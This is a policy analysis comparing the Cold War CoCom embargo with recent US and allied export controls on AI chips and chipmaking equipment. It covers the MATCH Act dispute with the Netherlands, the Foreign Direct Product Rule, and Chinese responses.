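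Just Security applies this approach to chipmaking equipment. Its "CoCom 2.0" would have six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. They might later extend the controls to the rest of the semiconductor supply chain. The case for a standing group rests partly on timing. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at the same time. After the United States reached a deal with the Dutch and Japanese in 2023, however, Chinese firms stockpiled older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, until Dutch rules caught up in September 2024.

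In April 2026 a House committee approved two bills that would supply what Just Security calls carrots and sticks. The STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to seek common controls with allies, and trade agreements could reward those that joined. The MATCH Act would extend American controls to chipmaking equipment from allies that failed to adopt comparable restrictions by a deadline. It would do so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Just Security compares this threat to the Battle Act.

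The Battle Act is a weaker precedent for the MATCH Act than it appears. It let presidents continue aid to governments that had permitted listed shipments, and they always did. The MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to act once the deadline passed, China's state news agency Xinhua reports in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). That is closer to the automatic rule that some senators wanted in 1951 but Congress did not adopt. The Battle Act also threatened to withhold American aid, while the MATCH Act would apply American law to what a Dutch company sells.

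The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers a few days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but he offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. The dispute is therefore more about compulsion than common controls.

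According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China*, the same objection came up in 1950. When the commerce secretary wanted an "unequivocal effort" to make Europe comply, the ambassador in London warned that attempts to "dragoon" Europeans would breed resentment and could damage political and military cooperation. Negotiating with allies takes experienced staff, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many of the experts who worked out earlier deals and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

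### Lind and Mastanduno's case against

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, wrote the fullest argument against reviving CoCom. They find it hard to say whether the original worked. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so CoCom failed if its purpose was to prevent that. It is less clear whether CoCom preserved a Western lead in military technology. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. They also cite Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

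They draw three lessons from this record. The most general is that controls expand. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence", and CoCom's members also meant to be selective. But a modern army depends on the civilian economy, so almost any technology can seem militarily useful. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling the know-how to design and make products instead of the products. It even argued for controls on ordinary computers because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

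Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to respond to Soviet conduct, including the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. In 1979 Soviet units entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped to equip. Acheson and Schuman had argued over restricting trucks in 1950, and after the invasion the restriction Schuman had called "useless" looked sensible to many in Washington.

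Lind and Mastanduno's next lesson is that the target country obtains the technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, about 60 of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that these acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

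Some Western firms supplied the Soviet Union knowingly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold it computer-controlled milling machines and the equipment to run them. A Leningrad shipyard used these to make quieter submarine propellers, which were much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba refused the sale at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. Bown recounts that when the sale became public in 1987, other governments investigated their own companies and found more violations. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000, while one estimate put the cost of restoring the American ability to track the submarines at $8 billion.

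This is good evidence that CoCom leaked, but it does not show that controls were useless. If a few milling machines helped the Soviet navy so much, the navy had presumably suffered without them. Similarly, if stolen technology closed a gap by about six years, as the Pentagon estimated, then withholding it had some value, and a gap of at least four years remained. The figures are also rough. Mountain's figure of two to five years in 1978 is hard to reconcile with a lead of 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s unless the two measured different things, and the Pentagon had an interest in showing that looser controls were dangerous.

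Lind and Mastanduno offer a stronger objection to the CoCom precedent than its leaks. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but could not spread it through its economy, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Managers at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese firms compete in world markets and are much better at absorbing the technology they acquire, so Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to achieve less against them and perhaps to speed up Chinese innovation.

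Their last lesson is that enforcement divides allies. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies working on a pipeline from Siberia. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against America's allies. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and the United States eventually backed down.

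The United States imposed the pipeline sanctions outside CoCom to punish Soviet behaviour, and extended them to Europe without its allies' consent. In Førland's terms, their punitive purpose makes them a sanction rather than part of the strategic embargo. An advocate of a new committee could cite the crisis as a reason to create one. Lind and Mastanduno would answer that American frustration with a leaky embargo makes such measures tempting, and that CoCom did not prevent them in 1982.

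Lind and Mastanduno also think cooperation was easier under CoCom. Most members faced a Soviet threat close to home, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of their total trade. CoCom also had regular meetings and common rules, which today's allies lack. Lind and Mastanduno grant that a formal regime could harmonise controls and improve enforcement.

Some critics reject a new CoCom for two reasons. Joining would force governments to choose, or appear to choose, publicly between the United States and China. Some, such as South Korea, might refuse, and Washington would then have to punish an ally or accept a gap in the controls. A formal regime would also encourage the United States to add other aims, such as the human rights and supply chain goals that Wolf and Weinstein propose, and each addition would make agreement harder. These critics would rather have few controls and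 avoid imposing them on allied firms.

The founding years support much of this argument but weaken its conclusion. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say CoCom was informal because governments hesitated to take sides in 1949. Those governments could meet regularly in private and sign nothing, so they did not have to choose between a public treaty and separate deals with Washington. Such a committee might suit South Korea better than a charter would. Secrecy would be harder to maintain now, though CSIS says the steps the Netherlands and Japan have already taken against Chinese chipmakers have often been discreet.

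### Goods that nobody could follow

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, take a middle position. They write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but describe at length how badly members enforced it. Of the 17 members, only the United States controlled the resale of its goods to other countries. Once a machine left the factory, nobody could reliably follow it. Smugglers sent computers through third countries or lied about who would use them. In the Toshiba case, the sellers did not use a third country. The Norwegian trade ministry recorded the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict.

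Galeev and Sastry's account of what happened next resembles Lind and Mastanduno's. Soviet ministries competed for the same smuggled goods, and a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer. Like the critics, Galeev and Sastry therefore have difficulty separating the effect of the embargo from that of Soviet waste, and their conclusion that CoCom worked is more favorable than their evidence requires.

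Advocates of a new CoCom want joint controls to include a way to track goods after sale, such as a registry recording where exported AI chips are. They also warn against expecting too much, because CoCom enforced its rules imperfectly even under nearly ideal conditions.

The governments that agreed on transit and transaction controls in 1954 faced the same problem. They did not try to track each item. Tracking would have been hopeless for copper but may be feasible for expensive chips with serial numbers.

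### Do embargo lists always grow?

Nearly all of Lind and Mastanduno's evidence that control lists expand comes from the 1970s and 1980s. In the founding years, their claim fits the Korean War period but not 1954, when the members cut the embargo list by more than a third. The later record is just as uneven, since by their own account CoCom kept to a narrow embargo in the 1960s and granted exceptions freely in the 1970s. In *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, Vaughan and Feng (2022) doubt that a new regime could match CoCom, but they draw the opposite lesson about its lists, that commercial pressure eventually forced Washington to accept significant cuts.

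CoCom's record suggests that controls expand in a crisis, as they did after Korea and Afghanistan, and shrink when the crisis passes and allies press for trade. The claim that lists always grow is therefore wrong as a rule about CoCom. It also matters whose list is growing. The Pentagon's fifteen areas of technology were an American list, which Washington then tried to persuade its partners to copy. Because CoCom required unanimity, any partner could block its adoption, whereas a country that negotiates alone with Washington cannot veto what the others adopt.

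Critics can still draw on the 1954 cut to the embargo list. Even after the cut, the list was roughly twice as long as the lowest estimate for 1949. The cut also followed a truce in Korea and did not apply to China. Advocates of a new regime would need to explain what event comparable to the Korean truce might lead to cuts during a rivalry with China that could last for decades.

Advocates and critics can both draw on the bargain of CoCom's founding years, in which Britain got shorter control lists and the United States got better control of goods in transit. A modern equivalent might exempt older chipmaking equipment in return for serious tracking of the newest chips and machines. That would meet Lind and Mastanduno's demand for narrow controls and Galeev and Sastry's demand for enforcement, and it would give allies a reason to join other than fear of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

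Such a bargain is harder to reconcile with the advocates' wider aims. Even Just Security's equipment-only plan, which covers a narrow range of goods, is also meant to stop China from dominating the production of ordinary chips for cars and refrigerators. A Dutch or German minister could accept an embargo on machines for making military AI chips and still question, as Schuman did about trucks, whether chips for refrigerators are strategic.

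## Where the comparison with AI chip controls holds and where it fails

Britain could bargain hard in 1954 because its own factories made many of the goods on the lists. The Netherlands is in a similar, though weaker, position today with chipmaking equipment. No ally is in that position with AI chips, and much of the comparison with CoCom depends on this difference.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

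The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, went on selling China slightly slower models. The bureau judged these almost as good for training AI, according to CSIS, and in October 2023 it tightened the limits to cover them. It also began requiring licences for sales to 43 more countries, because Chinese firms were buying through them. In December 2024 it added 24 types of equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to fetch data quickly, Lind and Mastanduno report.

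An American official admitted in 2022 that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both began requiring export licences for equipment they had not previously controlled. Japan's new requirements covered 23 types.

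Washington then loosened its own chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but by August it was allowing sales again. Later that year President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

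A chip qualifies for the new review if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations, and an H200 scores a little under 16,000. Like the diesel engine entry of 1949, the rule uses two measurements in place of a military judgement. It also has something close to a List II quota, since shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

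Chip deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

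Two days later a new American rule on remote access took effect. Chinese firms had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly that of 750 H200s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies there.

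The January policy on H200 sales was still in effect at the start of December, though Nvidia was shipping nothing under it. The MATCH Act, which would force allies to match American equipment controls, was not yet law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before the holiday recess, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

### What Washington can compel

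Because Washington could withdraw Marshall aid, the aid gave it influence over European governments, but it gave no legal authority over a machine that a European firm had built from European parts. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959, the United States claims such authority over many foreign goods. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American machines or designs it with American software, the United States can treat the chip as subject to US export law, even when the seller and the buyer are both foreign. Hardly any factory can make chips without such tools.

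For AI chips this power is close to complete. An American company designs the H200 and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so Washington has authority over the seller and claims authority over the manufacturer. Taiwan's cooperation helps with enforcement, but the control does not depend on Taiwanese law. The November rule kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips and covered five more countries without needing their governments' agreement. By contrast, Washington had to bargain with its CoCom partners until 1954 to get better control of goods in transit.

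Equipment is a harder case. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to foreign-made chipmaking machines. CSIS explains that the new test can cover a machine containing any American-origin chip, and that the definition of such a chip includes those made on American machines, which means practically all chips. On paper, Washington therefore has jurisdiction over almost any modern chipmaking machine.

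But Washington has been reluctant to use this claim against close allies. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". The official called American extraterritorial controls "hammers in the background" and said that using them would cause great diplomatic trouble. In this respect the rule resembles the Battle Act's threat to end aid. If that threat had any effect, it did so without being carried out.

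The MATCH Act would make the threat much harder to leave in the background. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The bill targets immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are a generation older than EUV, and support for machines that China already has. Such complex machines need spare parts and specialists for years after their sale, so a ban on servicing could reduce what Chinese factories produce now, whereas a ban on new sales would mostly limit their growth.

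Washington may also be unable to use its full legal power against ASML, because a serious attempt to punish the company could damage America's own supply of AI chips. The factories that make Nvidia's most advanced chips need ASML's machines. In 1949, by contrast, Western Europe needed American aid far more than the United States needed European machinery.

The power may also weaken with use. Lind and Mastanduno cite satellites, where American restrictions encouraged foreign firms to design products without American parts. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Every new claim of jurisdiction gives foreign suppliers more reason to replace American technology, although doing so in a lithography machine would probably take much longer than it did in satellites.

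### What the allies stand to lose

CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises reminded them of the Soviet threat. Today's equipment suppliers differ more in how they see China. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking Beijing and being drawn into a war. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat, and Lind and Mastanduno think NATO's concern about China comes largely from its support for Russia.

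They conclude that cooperation should be harder now. CoCom's founding years only partly support this, because governments close to the threat were not always keen on controls. Norway and Denmark were wary of economic warfare because they were exposed to Soviet attack and did not want to provoke it. South Korea's caution today looks much like theirs.

The difference in trade is clearer. Soviet-bloc trade was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025. It also accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act's controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, 葉 reports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. One company's potential losses are not comparable with a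 country's share of trade, but they help explain why the Dutch government is so involved. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

Belgium was already receiving Marshall aid when it asked for compensation in 1949, so Washington could at least say that cooperation came with a large benefit. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the Netherlands gets no such benefit, and Dutch companies at best avoid a penalty.

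China can also retaliate much more strongly than the Soviet Union could. It supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. It has warned South Korea not to sell American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths. In 2022, as the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, the Chinese ambassador there said China "won't just swallow this".

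Retaliation has worked on the United States too. Washington allowed H20 sales again in August 2025, reportedly as part of an exchange in which China relaxed its controls on critical minerals. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still expected concern about Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. This is a serious weakness in the comparison with CoCom, because the Soviet bloc had nothing like China's ability to make the embargo's leading member change its mind.

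### Bilateral deals instead of a committee

An ally that wants to control chipmaking equipment can usually find a law that allows it. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's export regulation that permits national controls for "reasons of public security". Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which dates from 1949, the year the Consultative Group first met.

According to CSIS, no ally has a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. EU countries have no export control list of forbidden buyers and must use sanctions law instead, while Japan's list covers only buyers connected to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If Washington blacklists a Chinese chipmaker, a Dutch or Japanese firm may therefore still be free to sell it anything not on a national control list. Lind and Mastanduno write that South Korean firms have cut their sales of advanced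 chips to comply with American rules, though their government has passed no controls of its own.

CoCom's members also relied on separate national laws, but they shared a control list and a regular forum for debating it. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not fill that role for chips because adding an item can take up to three years, even in favourable circumstances.

Washington has instead made arrangements one country at a time. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries, which makes more licence exceptions available. The last attempt at a worldwide system for AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. The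 United States had decided the tiers itself, and other governments had no committee in which to contest their place before the rule appeared.

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a standing group. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to bring partner countries together on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. It began as a declaration about secure supply, without a common embargo list or a procedure for approving exceptions, so to date it resembles the supply chain half of Wolf and Weinstein's proposal more than it resembles CoCom.

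In August 2026 Washington also reportedly warned partners not to join Chinese AI initiatives. Such a warning forces partners to choose between the United States and China even without a formal regime, which Lind and Mastanduno fear would force the same choice. Washington is arguably asking more of its partners than CoCom required of its members, who only had to control certain goods.

Negotiating separately suits Washington where it can act alone. A rule on remote access that needed unanimous consent might have taken years, and Chinese firms could have rented or bought a great deal of computing power in the meantime. A committee would be most useful for equipment, where negotiating separately causes the delay and China can stockpile machines while Washington persuades one supplier after another.

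### What China does with the technology

The Soviet Union's main difficulty was using the Western technology it obtained. American and West German firms helped it build its most advanced chip factory. But the historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying Western designs kept Soviet industry behind, because the technology had advanced by the time engineers reproduced a plant.

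Chinese firms have done much better. Without EUV machines, SMIC used older DUV machines to make chips of the 7- and 5-nanometre generations, though a smaller share of them worked than at TSMC. Huawei has built a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many of them recruited from the leading foreign suppliers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, having trained it on chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

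The controls did not stop Chinese progress in these cases, but they may still have had an effect. One expert estimates that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 of the slower H800 chips to do what an American firm does with 1,000 H100s. The extra chips also use more electricity. The controls therefore work partly by raising costs, and a rich company with state support can afford costs that would have stopped a Soviet factory manager.

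China evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing restricted imports itself, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes a home market that Chinese-made chips were already taking over. This weakens Lind and Mastanduno's suspicion that controls speed up Chinese innovation by creating scarcity. It also weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent. But large Chinese internet companies each took about 10,000 H200s when they could get them, so domestic supply was not yet enough.

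They have also had other ways to get computing power. Journalists reported that smugglers moved about $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China early in Trump's second term, often through companies in third countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian entities.

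Smuggling would have been familiar to CoCom's officials, but renting chips was often legal. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms even outside China. A Malaysian company could still own the chips and rent out their use. The closest parallel from the 1950s is the London merchant who sold foreign copper to Poland without bringing it into Britain. In both cases the government controlled the movement of goods across its border, but the sale or rental took place elsewhere. Data centres, however, are easier to find than cargoes of copper, and a seller can keep checking who uses them.

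How much this matters depends on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group projects how many times more computing power would be installed in the United States than would be available to Chinese firms, under two scenarios. In the looser one, Chinese firms can rent from large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

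| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls make a large difference in 2027 whatever China does. By 2030, they make a much larger difference if Chinese chip production grows slowly than if it grows quickly, and that growth depends heavily on chipmaking equipment. So although Washington can control AI chips largely alone, the long-run value of its controls depends partly on Dutch and Japanese decisions about that equipment.

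### Washington as the lenient member

By the 1970s the United States was no longer always CoCom's strictest member. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. Lind and Mastanduno note that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether. A French government later defended its own sale of milling machines partly by saying that détente had been "in vogue".

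The H200 sales put today's allies in a similar position. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed staff to approve the sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In the same year, members of Congress demanded that ASML stop selling older chipmaking machines to China. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why Nvidia may sell China a chip for training advanced AI when ASML may not service a machine there that makes less advanced chips.

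Washington can answer that a chip provides a fixed amount of computing, while a chipmaking machine can produce chips for years and engineers can learn from it how to build another. The exception for prototypes on the 1B list rested on much the same reasoning. But the argument is less persuasive because the US government collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. The tariff invites suspicion of commercial motives, which the State Department wanted to avoid in 1948.

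The old division inside Washington has also reversed. The Commerce Department, which wanted to coerce the allies in 1950, eased the controls on chips in 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the stricter November rule. An ally deciding whether to give up sales has to guess which policy will last.

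CoCom's procedure made such changes of policy visible to the other members but did not prevent them. Under CoCom, the United States would have had to request an exception in Paris for a sale like that of the H200, and any other member government could have objected or asked for an exception in return. The Netherlands and Japan had no comparable say in January 2026.
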